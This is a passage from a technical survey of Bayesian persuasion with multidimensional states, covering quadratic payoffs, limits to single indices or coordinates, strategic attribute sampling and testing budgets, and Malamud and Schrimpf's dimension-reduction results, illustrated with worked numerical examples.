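where θ is the angle between the coordinate and the best index after the rescaling by Σ^(1/2). If the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, an angle of 5 degrees costs 0.03, or 1 percent of the gain, and an angle of 45 degrees costs 2, or two thirds of it.

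### Four cases

Each case in the table has two Gaussian coordinates with variance 1. The coordinates are independent except in case C, where their correlation is 0.9.

| Case | Payoff | Unrestricted gain | Index gain | Coordinate gain | Best index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. V = (1 2; 2 1) | x̂₁² + 4x̂₁x̂₂ + x̂₂² | 3 | 3 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| B. V = diag(3, 1) | 3x̂₁² + x̂₂² | 4 | 3 | 3 | x₁ |
| C. V = identity, correlation 0.9 | x̂₁² + x̂₂² | 2 | 1.9 | 1.81 | x₁ + x₂ |
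| D. V = (0 0.5; 0.5 0) | x̂₁x̂₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ |

**Conflict between dimensions (A).** This is Tamura's earlier example. The eigenvalues are 3 for the sum of the coordinates and −1 for their difference, so the principal reports only the sum. Reporting x₁ instead reveals as much about the difference as about the sum, so the principal gets the average of 3 and −1, which is 1.

The coordinate limit reduces the sender's gain by a smaller share as the correlation ρ between the dimensions rises. Her gain is 3(1 + ρ) from the best index and 1 + 4ρ + ρ² from a single coordinate. At ρ = 0.5 these are 4.5 and 3.25, so the limit reduces her gain by 28 percent, compared with 67 percent at ρ = 0. Once ρ is below about −0.27, news that raises one estimate lowers the other by so much that she prefers disclosing nothing to disclosing either coordinate. Disclosing the sum can still help her in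 that range, with a gain of 1.5 at ρ = −0.5.

**Several useful dimensions (B).** Both eigenvalues are positive, so she would like to reveal everything, and any limit to one dimension lowers her payoff. Choosing weights doesn't help, because an index that mixes the two coordinates yields a weighted average of 3 and 1, which is less than the 3 she gets from x₁ alone. She reports x₁ under either limit and loses a quarter of the gain from full disclosure.

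The prior affects which coordinate she reports. If x₂ had variance 4, the eigenvalues of W would be 3 and 4. She would report x₂ and gain 4 out of a possible 7, even though each unit of variance in its estimate is worth only a third as much to her as a unit for x₁. With r positive eigenvalues, the index limit removes the largest share of her gain when they are all equal, leaving her only 1/r of it.

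When the coordinates are independent, the gain from full disclosure is the sum of the gains from reporting each coordinate separately. If full disclosure is optimal and there are k coordinates, reporting the best single coordinate therefore provides at least 1/k of the gain.

**Correlation as a substitute (C).** Here the principal wants the receiver to be accurate about both coordinates, and the total variance he fails to explain is 2 minus her gain. When |ρ| = 0.9, reporting x₁ leaves 0.19 unexplained, all of it in x₂, while reporting the best index leaves 0.1, divided equally between the two coordinates. In general, the index gains 1 + |ρ| and the coordinate gains 1 + ρ². Under either limit, she would therefore lose half the unconstrained gain if the coordinates were independent, and almost none of it if they were almost perfectly correlated.

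Correlation substitutes for a second report only if the sender values what the coordinates have in common. Suppose a comparison site earns more when the receiver's estimates of two products are further apart. Its payoff is (x̂₁ − x̂₂)², and the correlation is again 0.9. Reporting the difference is optimal and gains 0.2. Reporting one product gains only 0.01, because a receiver who hears that one is good expects the other to be almost as good. Limiting the site to one coordinate therefore loses 95 percent of the gain, compared with 50 percent if the products were independent.

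**Complementary dimensions (D).** The payoff is the product of the two estimates. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and the sender reports only x₁, the receiver's estimate of x₂ stays at 0, so the product is 0. The coordinate limit therefore removes her entire gain from disclosure, while the index limit removes none of it because she can still report the sum. With correlation ρ, reporting one coordinate gains ρ, which is as much as full disclosure but less than the (1 + ρ)/2 from reporting the sum.

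Wang's platform has this payoff with uniform coordinates, and it too would gain nothing by reporting only product value or only its commission.

### What the limits would cost in Tamura's applications

Tamura's model of a monopolist that chooses what to reveal about quality and cost is a version of case D with the sign reversed. The table uses Tamura's expressions for profit and welfare to give each side's gain over disclosing nothing when the two shocks are independent and Gaussian with variance 1.

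| What the firm reveals | Firm | Consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality minus cost (the firm's choice) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Quality only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.618 × quality minus cost (best for total welfare) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

If a regulator let the firm advertise only quality, consumers' gain would double but total welfare would fall by a third. The consumers' gain is also fragile, because the firm would be indifferent between advertising quality and saying nothing.

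The central bank in his two-period model loses less from the limit. With the same shocks and parameters as before, it would keep 75 percent of its gain if it could report only the employment shock. Reporting only the target shock is worse for the bank than saying nothing, because the damage to future policy outweighs the benefit today.

For the principal with two sales agents, the effect of each limit depends on her coordination weight δ. Suppose the market conditions are Gaussian with the same variance as before. At δ = 1 she keeps three quarters of her unrestricted gain with one index and half of it with one coordinate. At δ = 4 she keeps all of it with one index and a third with one coordinate. The index limit has no effect once δ reaches 2.5, but she always loses at least half the gain under the coordinate limit.

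These figures assume that both agents receive the same message. If she can send them separate messages, one index for each agent is as good as full disclosure. At δ = 1 she tells agent 1 the value of (2/3)x₁ + (1/3)x₂ and agent 2 the value of (1/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂. Each number is the target that agent would choose if he knew the whole state, and he is willing to adopt it. Miyashita and Ui's results imply something similar for quadratic games in general. A designer can send each agent only a recommended action, and under an invertibility condition, every optimal recommendation is a linear function of the Gaussian state. Limiting each private message to one index then does not reduce the designer's payoff, as long as the weights can differ between agents.

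### What changes if the state is not Gaussian

If the state is not Gaussian, the unrestricted gain may be less than the sum of the positive eigenvalues. For a finite number of states, Sayin and Başar show how to calculate the exact optimum. Let Ξᵢⱼ be the probability that two independent draws from the receiver's posterior after a given message, averaged over messages, are states i and j. The expected payoff is linear in the entries Ξᵢⱼ. With up to four states, a matrix Ξ corresponds to some disclosure rule if and only if it is symmetric and positive semidefinite, has no negative entries, and has rows that sum to the prior probabilities. Standard software can therefore find the best rule for two coordinates with two values each, which make four states. With five or more states, Ξ must meet a stricter condition that is harder to check.

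Suppose the coordinates in the four cases are 1 or −1 with equal probability. The unrestricted gains remain 3, 4, 2 and 0.5. The gains from disclosing a single coordinate are also unchanged, because the receiver's estimate of x₂ given x₁ is still ρx₁. Only the index gains change. The index 2x₁ + x₂ takes a different value in each of the four states, so it reveals both coordinates, and the index limit no longer reduces the gain in cases B and C.

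With continuous states, an index can't reveal everything, but the sender may still gain more than the largest eigenvalue by disclosing one. If the coordinates in case B are uniform with variance 1, she gains about 3.02 by reporting x₁ + 0.09x₂, slightly more than the 3 she gets from reporting x₁ alone. An unusually high value of this index implies that x₂ is probably high as well as x₁. The receiver therefore learns something about x₂ at the extremes, and because the weight on x₂ is small, he loses very little accuracy about x₁.

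In cases A and D, revealing the sum is optimal for any prior that stays the same when the two coordinates are swapped. As in Wang's uniform example, this is because a receiver who learns the sum has equal estimates of both coordinates. Dworczak and Kolotilin derive the sum's optimality for the product payoff of case D as a corollary of their result on when a weighted sum is optimal. In case D, revealing a single coordinate yields no gain whenever the coordinates are independent.

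The result that she should reveal a coordinate exactly or not at all also holds for any distribution with independent coordinates. It can fail if the coordinates are nonlinearly related, even when they are uncorrelated. Let x₁ be standard normal and x₂ = (x₁² − 1)/√2, which has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with x₁. If the payoff is x̂₁² − x̂₂², the formula predicts a gain of 1 from reporting x₁. But the receiver can work out x₂ from x₁, so the gain is 0. If she reveals only whether x₁ is positive, his estimate of x₂ stays at 0 and she gains 2/π, or about 0.64.

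### What changes if the payoff is not quadratic

With a cutoff decision, exact revelation is no longer best, even if the state is Gaussian. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and the receiver acts if he expects their sum to be at least 1. The probabilities below follow from Jia and colleagues' pooling rule for cutoffs.

| Message depends on | Revealed exactly | Best pooling |
|---|---|---|
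| x₁ only | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.24 | 0.56 |

No rule that uses the whole state does better than 0.56, so the index limit does not lower the principal's payoff here. The same holds for any prior and any receiver whose decision depends only on his estimate of a fixed weighted sum, provided that the principal cares only about whether he acts. She can report on that sum, which contains everything about the state that affects his decision. In the earlier example with three correlated states, separate sources could persuade the receiver with probability at most 3/22, but a single report on the sum would have achieved the full 1/2.

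In this example, the coordinate limit binds and reduces the gain by 32 percent. This loss also depends on the cutoff and would be zero at a cutoff of 0, where the sender persuades the receiver without disclosing anything. The quadratic formulas, by contrast, depend only on variances and payoff weights.

When payoffs are neither quadratic nor a function of one sum, counting positive eigenvalues no longer shows whether an index limit binds. *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* finds that the best projection is generally curved, so a principal who must use a weighted sum may lose even if the best message varies along only one dimension.

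## Which dimension is disclosed when the two sides weigh the dimensions differently?

A principal and a receiver who care about the same facts may weigh them differently. Suppose the receiver sets a budget equal to his expected value of x₁ + x₂, where the coordinates are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The principal wants the budget to be close to w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and her loss is the squared difference. If her weights are (1, 0), revealing x₁ alone is the best she can do under any rule, and it gains her 1 compared with revealing nothing. If her weights are (1, 0.5), revealing x₁ alone still gains 1, but the best unrestricted message gains 1.207.

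### One action and two sets of weights

Let a be the receiver's action and b the action the principal would like. If she reveals nothing, he chooses 0 and she loses var(b) on average. Any other rule costs her var(a) − 2 cov(a, b) + var(b), so

gain = 2 cov(a, b) − var(a).

She wants his action to move with her ideal action, but she pays for every movement that doesn't match it.

If the sender reveals x₁, the receiver chooses a = x₁. If her weights are (1, 0), this is her ideal action, so her loss falls from 1 to 0. If they are (1, 0.5), his action misses her ideal by half of x₂, and her loss falls from 1.25 to 0.25, also a gain of 1. Revealing x₂ as well doesn't help in the second case, because he then chooses x₁ + x₂, which also misses her ideal by half of x₂.

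She can't simply tell him the value of x₁ + 0.5x₂ and expect him to choose it. That number is also evidence about x₁ + x₂, and he responds by choosing 1.2 times as much. In general, he is willing to choose a = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ only if a is his expected value of x₁ + x₂ given the message. This requires cov(a, x₁ + x₂) = var(a), or

c₁ + c₂ = c₁² + c₂².

The points (c₁, c₂) that satisfy this equation form a circle centered at (½, ½). The circle includes silence at (0, 0), reports on one coordinate at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and full disclosure at (1, 1). The principal's expected loss is the squared distance from (c₁, c₂) to her own weights (w₁, w₂), so she should pick the point on the circle closest to them.

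For weights (1, 0.5), that point is (½ + 1/√2, ½), or (1.207, 0.5). The receiver then puts exactly the weight the sender wants on x₂ and slightly too much on x₁. The sender's loss is 0.207² = 0.043, so she gains 1.25 − 0.043 = 1.207. The message x₁ + 0.414x₂ produces this action. The gain also equals the one positive eigenvalue of her payoff matrix, (1 + √2)/2, so by Tamura's bound no nonlinear or noisy rule can give her a larger gain.

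| Principal's weights | Gain from x₁ alone | Gain from both coordinates | Best message | Gain from best message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | x₁ + 0.41x₂ | 1.21 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | x₁ | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0 | x₁ | 0.6 |
| (0.4, 0) | −0.2 | −1.2 | x₁ − 0.54x₂ | 0.12 |

Reporting x₁ alone is best for the sender when her weights add up to 1, half the receiver's total, and w₁ is the larger. Otherwise, limiting her to one coordinate lowers her payoff unless she prefers silence, which happens only if her weights are equal and at most ½. In the last row of the table, reporting either coordinate is worse for her than silence, but reporting a linear combination of the two is better. Limiting her to one such index doesn't lower her payoff in any row, because the receiver chooses a single number and the state is Gaussian.

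### Choosing which attributes to sample

Often the principal can't mix coordinates and can only choose which facts to look into, and both sides then see what she finds. *Attributes* (Bardhi 2024) studies this problem for a complex project with many correlated attributes, such as a social program that will affect many communities. One side samples a few attributes to influence the other side's decision, and the two sides weigh the attributes differently. Bardhi calls the side that samples "the agent" and the side that decides "the principal", whereas the persuasion literature calls them the principal and the receiver.

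Bardhi models the attributes' values as a Gaussian process, so any finite set of them is jointly normal. A covariance function specifies how similar any two attributes are. If we rank communities by median income, for example, the program's effects in two communities with similar incomes will be highly correlated, so a pilot in one helps predict the effect in the other.

The sampler faces the same trade-off as in the gain formula above. She wants the two sides' estimates of the project's value to move together, which Bardhi calls alignment, and she wants the receiver's decision to vary little for a given alignment. A sample that reveals a lot about attributes only the receiver cares about makes his decision vary without bringing it closer to what she wants.

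The main results rely on what Bardhi calls the nearest-attribute property, which means that the estimate of an unsampled attribute depends only on the closest sampled attribute on each side. Suppose the attributes lie on a line from 0 to 1, each has variance 1, and the correlation between two of them is e^(−2d), where d is the distance between them. If the sample contains 0.2 and 0.8, the estimate for 0.5 is 0.42 times the sum of the two sampled values. Adding 0.9 to the sample wouldn't change that estimate.

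Smoother processes can violate this property. Bardhi's *Supplement to "Attributes"* (2024) gives an example in which the correlation between attributes decays exponentially in the squared distance between them, and the project's value is the average of all attributes. If correlation is very strong and the sample contains 0.2 and 0.4, the estimate of the average is close to 1.5 times the result at 0.4 minus half the result at 0.2. For a given result at 0.4, a better result at 0.2 therefore lowers the estimate, because it suggests that values fall to the right, where most of the attributes lie.

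Under the nearest-attribute property, every attribute in the best sample matters to at least one side, and at most two of them matter to only one side. Some cases with exponentially falling correlation show which attributes are sampled.

- **The two sides agree.** If both weigh all attributes equally, the best pair of attributes lies between (1/3, 2/3), the limit when correlation is weak, and (1/4, 3/4), the limit when it is strong. The sampler never picks the ends. She would pick them if the attributes were noisy signals about one underlying fact, because she would then want the signals to overlap as little as possible.
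- **The two sides care about separate ranges.** Suppose the receiver cares only about attributes from 0 to 0.4, and the principal only about those from 0.6 to 1. She samples one attribute, even if she may sample more. A second one in her own range would not change his decision, since he extrapolates only from the closest. Sampling in his range would make his decision vary too much. With the correlation e^(−2d), Bardhi's formula puts the best attribute at 0.685. If she made the decision herself, she would sample the middle of her range, 0.8.
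- **The two ranges overlap.** If the principal samples two or more attributes, she takes all of them from the overlap.

She may also prefer not to sample at all. Under the nearest-attribute property, this happens exactly when the receiver's estimate would respond more than twice as strongly as hers to every attribute she could sample. With separate ranges and very strong correlation, she samples nothing if her range is less than half as long as his.

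### One sample, one favorite attribute each

Bardhi also works out the case in which each side cares about a single attribute and the principal may sample only one. Let p be the correlation of the sampled attribute with her favorite and r its correlation with the receiver's favorite. All attributes have variance 1. The receiver's decision is r times the observed value, so

gain = 2pr − r².

Suppose the two favorites have correlation 0.5. The table gives her gain for sampled attributes at different points between them under two processes. Correlation falls exponentially with distance in the "rough" process and exponentially with the square of distance in the "smooth" one.

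| Sampled attribute | Gain, rough process | Gain, smooth process |
|---|---|---|
| Her favorite | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 24 percent of the way to his | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Halfway | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| His favorite | 0 | 0 |

In the rough process, the product pr is 0.5 at every point between the two favorites, so moving toward his favorite doesn't improve alignment. It only makes his decision more variable, so she samples her own favorite. In the smooth process, a small step away from her favorite barely lowers p but noticeably raises r. This improves alignment, and she moves about a quarter of the way toward his favorite.

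The sender never samples beyond the midpoint, whichever process applies. In the smooth case, her choice approaches the midpoint as correlation weakens and her own favorite as it strengthens. When attributes are almost perfectly correlated, the receiver learns about his favorite whichever one she samples, so she has no reason to compromise.

### When the receiver can only adopt or reject

The results change if the receiver makes a yes-or-no decision. *Optimal Discovery and Influence Through Selective Sampling* (Bardhi 2018) gives the example of a federal agency that picks pilot communities and a Congress that then decides whether to launch the program. The agency and Congress both already know how one community responded.

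If one party did both the sampling and the deciding, the first result would not affect which communities it should sample next. With two parties it does, because it determines how promising each thinks the program is. Disagreement is "drastic" if only one party would adopt the program on the evidence so far, and "mild" if both would adopt it or both would reject it. Under drastic disagreement, a sampler who may add one community always picks one between the two parties' favorites. Under mild disagreement, she may pick one beyond both favorites. For example, if an agency's favorite community is richer than Congress's, the agency may sample one even richer than its own favorite.

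A formula from the supplement shows why. Let m be the principal's prior expected value of the project and n the receiver's, with 0 the value of rejection to both. One more result moves their estimates by normally distributed amounts, with standard deviation t for her estimate and s for his. If the two estimates move together, her expected payoff is

m Φ(n/s) + t φ(n/s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. She always wants t to be higher. Whether she wants s to be higher depends on the disagreement.

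- **Drastic disagreement.** Let m = 0.5 and n = −0.5, with s = t = 1. Raising s to 1.2 raises her payoff from 0.506 to 0.535, because a more informative result is more likely to change his mind. She gives up some of her own information to give him more.
- **Mild disagreement.** Let m = 0.5 and n = 0.2. Raising s to 1.2 lowers her payoff from 0.681 to 0.677, because he would adopt anyway and new information may put him off. She moves away from his favorite, past her own. At first this costs her almost nothing, because her own information is at its peak at her favorite.

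If n = 0, s drops out of the formula and she samples her own favorite.

### Dividing a budget of tests

In Bardhi's model the principal either observes an attribute or doesn't. In *Strategic Attribute Learning*, Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025) let her choose how much to learn about each one. The principal, a researcher, divides a budget of T tests among independent, normally distributed attributes. The receiver, a decision maker, sees the results and chooses a number. Running τ tests on an attribute with prior variance Σ produces one signal with noise variance 1/τ, which explains an amount τΣ²/(1 + τΣ) of the attribute's variance. With Σ = 1, one test explains half of the variance and two tests explain two thirds.

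Suppose the principal gives an attribute weight w and the receiver gives it weight r. By the gain formula, each unit of variance that the tests explain is worth

λ = 2wr − r² = w² − (w − r)²

to her. If they agree, this is w², and any disagreement lowers it. If her weight is 1, λ is 1 when the receiver's weight is 1, 0.75 when it is 0.5 or 1.5, and 0 when it is 2. A receiver with too little weight wastes the information and one with too much overreacts to it.

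Benkert and colleagues prove that the principal divides her tests exactly like a single person who both tests and decides, and whose weight on each attribute is √λ, or 0 if λ is negative. The conflict therefore only changes the weights in a problem with a known solution. The single person first tests only the attribute with the highest product of weight and prior variance. Once another test there is worth no more than a first test on the next attribute, the person divides additional tests in proportion to the weights.

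Suppose both attributes have variance 1, the receiver's weights are (1, 1), the principal's are (1, 0.6), and she has two tests. A test is a unit of precision, so she can divide it between attributes. If she made the decision herself, she would allocate 1.5 tests to the first attribute and 0.5 to the second. Because the receiver makes it, her auxiliary weights are 1 and √0.2 = 0.447, and she allocates 1.76 and 0.24. If her weights were (1, 0.5) or (1, 0), the auxiliary weight on the second attribute would be 0, and she would allocate both tests to the first.

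The sender chooses to learn nothing if her weight on every attribute is at most half the receiver's. A person deciding alone does this only if no attribute matters to him. If the receiver responds to news more than twice as strongly as the sender would like, his response is worse for her than no response. The one-coordinate model of Munif and colleagues has the same threshold of one half for the same reason.

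These results assume independent attributes. If attributes are correlated, the receiver also learns about others when one is tested, and he may overreact to them. The equivalence with a single person then generally fails. Suppose the principal's weights are (1, 0) and the correlation is 0.5. When the receiver learns x₁, he chooses 1.5x₁ instead of the x₁ he would choose under independence, so the principal's gain from revealing x₁ falls from 1 to 0.75. Benkert and colleagues argue that their solution remains a useful approximation when correlation is weak.

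### Which analyst should a manager choose?

Benkert and colleagues apply the model to a manager who makes the final decision and must choose an analyst to do the testing. She would like an analyst with the same weights as hers, but may not find one. The model describes an analyst by two numbers. Sensitivity, β, scales the manager's weights up or down, and distortion, γ, tilts them toward one attribute. If the manager's weights are (1, 1), the analyst's are (β − γ, β + γ).

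Each of the four analysts in the table has one test to divide between two attributes, each with variance 1. The last column gives the variance in the manager's ideal decision that the test explains, out of a total of 2.

| Analyst's weights | Sensitivity β | Distortion γ | Tests on each attribute | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | None | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
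| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | ½ and ½ | 0.67 |
| (0.6, 1.4) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |

An analyst who shares the manager's priorities but has only 40 percent of her sensitivity thinks she overreacts to everything, so he tests nothing. An analyst with the same 40 percent sensitivity but distorted priorities cares enough about one attribute to test it. In general, more distortion never hurts the manager if β, the analyst's sensitivity relative to hers, is at most ½, and never helps her if β is above ½. Greater sensitivity in the analyst never hurts her.

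Benkert and colleagues conclude that organizations with many layers should want more diverse analysts at lower levels. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that lower-level analysts are less sensitive to new information. They support this assumption with a Gallup report that individual workers are less engaged than managers, but engagement is at best an indirect measure of how strongly someone thinks a decision should respond to news.

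They also use the model to ask how an advisor could restrain a politician who favors one of two social groups. The groups' ideal policies are independent with variance 1, and the politician chooses one policy for both. Suppose the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and there is one test. The table shows each group's expected loss under three possible testers.

| Who divides the test | Share for groups 1 and 2 | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Total loss |
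|---|---|---|---|---|
| The politician | 1 and 0 | 0.53 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| Advisor with weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Advisor with weights (0.44, 0.56) | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.77 |

The impartial advisor always splits the test equally between the two groups, because the politician's overuse of information about group 1 and underuse of information about group 2 reduce its value to the advisor by the same amount. This split makes the total loss as small as any advisor can make it, but group 2 still does worse than group 1. An advisor with a slight bias toward group 2 can make the groups do equally well. This raises the total loss, because the advisor concentrates on information that the politician mostly ignores, but the loss is still smaller than the politician would cause alone.

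### Observing an attribute or designing a signal about it

In both models the principal chooses what to investigate, but the result is disclosed exactly as found. Under unconstrained persuasion, she could also make a result less precise or combine it with others.

The earlier gain formulas imply that, with quadratic payoffs and independent attributes, adding noise to the disclosure of a single attribute never helps the sender. In Benkert and colleagues' model, noise comes only from having too few tests.

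Blending helps the principal. With weights (1, 0.5), she can gain at most 1 from tests, however many she runs, while the blended message gains 1.207. With weights (0.4, 0), she runs no tests, yet a blended message would gain 0.12. Blending helps because the receiver takes one action that depends on both attributes. If he took a separate action for each attribute, the best message with weights (1, 0.5) would gain only 1. Benkert and colleagues prove that the division of tests is the same whether the receiver takes one action or several, but this result doesn't extend to a principal who can blend.

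With a yes-or-no decision, blurring a single attribute can raise the sender's payoff substantially. In the case of drastic disagreement above, with m = 0.5, n = −0.5 and s = t = 1, if both sides see the result, the receiver adopts only when it raises his estimate by at least 0.5, and the sender's payoff is 0.506. Suppose instead that only she sees the result and she commits to recommending adoption whenever it is above −0.5, which is when her own estimate is positive. After a recommendation to adopt, his expected value is 0.009, so he is just willing to follow it. She gets her preferred decision after every result, and her payoff rises to 0.698, while his falls from 0.198 to 0.006. Under mild disagreement (n = 0.2), the same recommendation rule raises her payoff only from 0.681 to 0.698, because the two sides already agree about most results. Blurring also helped in the earlier two-coordinate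 example from Jia and colleagues.

Blurring can also help with quadratic payoffs if the receiver doesn't update exactly by Bayes' rule. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2022) lets his estimate differ from the correct one by up to a fixed amount, and the principal plans for the worst case. Suppose she wants him to estimate 0.75 times a standard normal x, and his estimate may be off by up to 1.5. Revealing x exactly is then worse for her than silence by 0.098, and adding noise doesn't make a linear message better than silence. But if she reveals x only when it is at least 1.5 away from zero, she does better than silence by 0.067. Revealing large values helps because the benefit of a correct response grows with the square of x, while the harm his error can add grows only in proportion to its size.

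## What does optimal disclosure look like when the state has many dimensions?

When the state varies continuously in many dimensions, an unrestricted principal usually does best to send each state to a point on a curve or surface with fewer dimensions than the state. *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction*, by Semyon Malamud and Andreas Schrimpf, proves this for smooth payoffs that depend on the posterior mean, whereas Tamura's eigenvalue count needs a quadratic payoff. The payoff limits the number of dimensions of the curve or surface, and the shape depends on both the payoff and the prior.

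### Why she does not need to randomize

The prosecutor in the first example had to randomize because she wanted to send g for 3/7 of innocent defendants, and all innocent defendants were in the same state. With a continuous state, a principal can instead choose which states receive which message.

Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1], and the principal's payoff has two equally high peaks, at posterior means of 0.4 and 0.6. The prior mean is 0.5, so she wants to induce each of them half the time. She could do this by randomizing, so that with probability 0.7 she names the half of the interval that contains the state, and otherwise she names the other half. She could also do it without randomizing, by sending one message for states between 0.35 and 0.85, which average 0.6, and another for all other states, which average 0.4.

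Malamud and Schrimpf prove that if the prior has a density, some optimal rule assigns a single message to each state. They first allow the principal only a finite number of messages, show that a rule without randomization is optimal in that case, and then let the number grow. Such a rule is also easier to enforce, because an outsider who later learns the state can check the message against it, but can't easily check a random draw.

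### The cost of moving a state

Let W(a) be the principal's payoff when the receiver's posterior mean is a. When she pools several states, she in effect moves each of them to their common average. Malamud and Schrimpf define the cost of moving state b to point a as

c(a, b) = W(b) − W(a) + DW(a)(a − b),

where DW(a) is the gradient of W at a. W(b) is what she would get by revealing b. The other terms subtract the height, above b, of the plane that touches the graph of W at a.

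The states in a pool average to a, so the term DW(a)(a − b) averages to zero within the pool. The average cost of a rule is therefore the payoff from full disclosure minus the payoff from the rule. The principal wants to minimize this difference, which is usually negative because pooling usually gives a higher payoff than full disclosure.

Malamud and Schrimpf use the term "optimal information manifold" for the set of posterior means that an optimal rule induces (a manifold is a curve, a surface or their equivalent in more dimensions). They prove that an optimal rule moves each state to the point on the manifold where the cost is lowest, much like projecting a point onto a line. Conversely, they show that a rule is optimal if it moves each state to its lowest-cost point, if every point is the average of the states moved there, and if the lowest cost is at most zero for every possible posterior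 mean.

For Wang's platform, whose payoff is the product of expected product value and expected commission, W(a) = a₁a₂ and DW(a) = (a₂, a₁). The cost simplifies to

c(a, b) = (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂).

When the prior is uniform, the manifold is the diagonal of the unit square. A product with value 0.9 and commission 0.3 can move to any point (t, t) at cost (t − 0.9)(t − 0.3), which reaches its minimum of −0.09 at t = 0.6. Revealing the product would earn the platform 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, but in the pool it contributes 0.36.

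The messages in an optimal rule are ordered, as in Rayo and Segal's model, so the manifold for this payoff is an increasing curve for any prior. The curve can't stop inside the square, because a product better in both dimensions than the last point would then have a positive cost everywhere on the curve.

The curve also determines which products the platform pools. Write it as a₂ = f(a₁). A product b that moves to (t, f(t)) must minimize (t − b₁)(f(t) − b₂) there, and setting the derivative to zero gives

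b₂ − f(t) = −f′(t)(b₁ − t).

This is a straight line through (t, f(t)) whose slope is minus the curve's slope at that point. Each pool is a segment of such a line. The segments are steep where the curve is steep, and they are perpendicular to the curve only where its slope is 1.

### Why the pools are thin

With a one-dimensional state, the principal pools wide intervals, such as the one from 0.5 to 1 in the earlier cutoff example. The platform's pools are line segments, which have no area, so it uses uncountably many messages, each with probability zero.

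The difference arises because, with two dimensions, a payoff can be convex in one direction and concave in another at the same point. If a pool had some width in a direction in which W is convex, the principal could raise her average payoff by splitting it into two groups whose averages lie slightly to either side of the old one. An optimal pool can therefore extend only in directions where splitting brings no such gain. On a line there is only one direction, so she either pools along it or reveals the state.

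Malamud and Schrimpf use the eigenvalues of the Hessian of W, the matrix of its second derivatives, to limit the dimensions of the pools and the manifold. With M dimensions, if the Hessian at a message's posterior mean has k positive eigenvalues, the pool has at most M − k dimensions. Near that point, the manifold has at most as many dimensions as the Hessian has non-negative eigenvalues. For a quadratic payoff, the Hessian is the same everywhere, and these limits agree with Tamura's count. For other payoffs, the limits can change from one region to another.

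Two of their extensions of the platform's problem show how much the count can vary. With 20 types of customer, a product has 21 features: the platform's commission and the product's value to each type. Type i buys with probability Gᵢ, a function of the value he expects.

- If every Gᵢ is convex, the platform gains from spreading out each type's estimate, and the manifold has 20 dimensions.
- If every Gᵢ is concave, the manifold is a curve, so the platform compresses 21 dimensions into one.

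In the other extension, a platform informs a customer about N products, each with its own value and commission. The state has 2N dimensions and the manifold has N, whatever the shape of the purchase probabilities. The estimates of value and commission need to rise together only on average across products, so for a single product, one message may give a higher estimated value and a lower estimated commission than another.

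Even with one product and one customer type, the manifold need not be increasing. If a customer who expects value v buys with probability G(v), the expected commission along the manifold, multiplied by the square root of G′(v), must rise with v. When G(v) = v, the expected commission itself must rise, as before. When G(v) = v², it may fall as v rises, but not faster than 1/√v. When G(v) = √v, it must rise faster than the fourth root of v. Rayo and Segal, who worked with a finite list of prospects, doubted that much could be said about the best pools for an arbitrary G, because its curvature can affect them strongly.

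### When the principal reveals only a direction

With a quadratic payoff and an unbounded state, the manifold extends to infinity. Malamud and Schrimpf call the directions in which W is convex "good" information. In the quadratic case, the principal reveals the full size of the good information, however extreme. They show that this changes if she dislikes extreme outcomes.

They adapt an example in which a lobbyist commissions an investigation to influence a politician. The politician chooses a policy a with several coordinates and wants it to match the state ω. The lobbyist wants it to be close to αω and also dislikes large policies, which adds a loss of γ|a|⁴, where |a| is the distance of a from zero. Apart from a term she can't influence, her payoff is

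W(a) = (2α − 1)|a|² − γ|a|⁴.

Let α = γ = 1, and let the state be uniform on a disc of radius 1. Her payoff then rises with the length of the policy until the length reaches 0.707, where her payoff is 0.25, and falls after that. The table gives her average payoff under several rules.

| What the lobbyist reveals | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the distance of ω from zero | 0 |
| One coordinate exactly | 0.125 |
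| Everything | 0.167 |
| Only the direction of ω | 0.247 |

If she reveals only the direction, she pools all states on the same line from the center to the rim. The politician then expects the state to be 2/3 of the way along that line, which is the average distance from the center on the disc, so all posterior means lie on a circle of radius 2/3. Her payoff is 0.247 out of a conceivable 0.25. At every point of the circle, her payoff is convex along the circle and concave along the radius, so she reveals the position along the circle and hides the distance from the center. With a one-dimensional state, the circle becomes two points, and the equivalent rule reveals only whether the state is positive or negative.

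Malamud and Schrimpf prove that revealing only the direction is optimal under three conditions. The prior and the payoff must look the same in every direction, the payoff must still be rising at the average distance β, and its graph, as a function of distance, must lie below its tangent at β. For the lobbyist, the last two conditions require β² to be at least (2α − 1)/(3γ) and less than (2α − 1)/(2γ). Malamud and Schrimpf claim about this example that the rule is optimal for every β above the upper limit, but those cases violate their second condition. The average distance then exceeds the lobbyist's favorite length, and she can do better by also blurring the direction until the politician's policy has exactly that length.

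Full disclosure can also be optimal with the same payoff. If the disc has radius 0.4 instead of 1, the payoff is convex over the whole disc, so the lobbyist reveals everything. Changing only the prior therefore changes her optimal message from one-dimensional to two-dimensional.

A weaker result holds much more generally. If the payoff is concave along every ray far from zero, the manifold is bounded even when the state is not. If the posterior means were unbounded, two of them would lie in nearly the same direction, with one much farther from zero than the other. The payoff would be concave between them, so the principal would gain by merging them.

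### Checking a rule with prices

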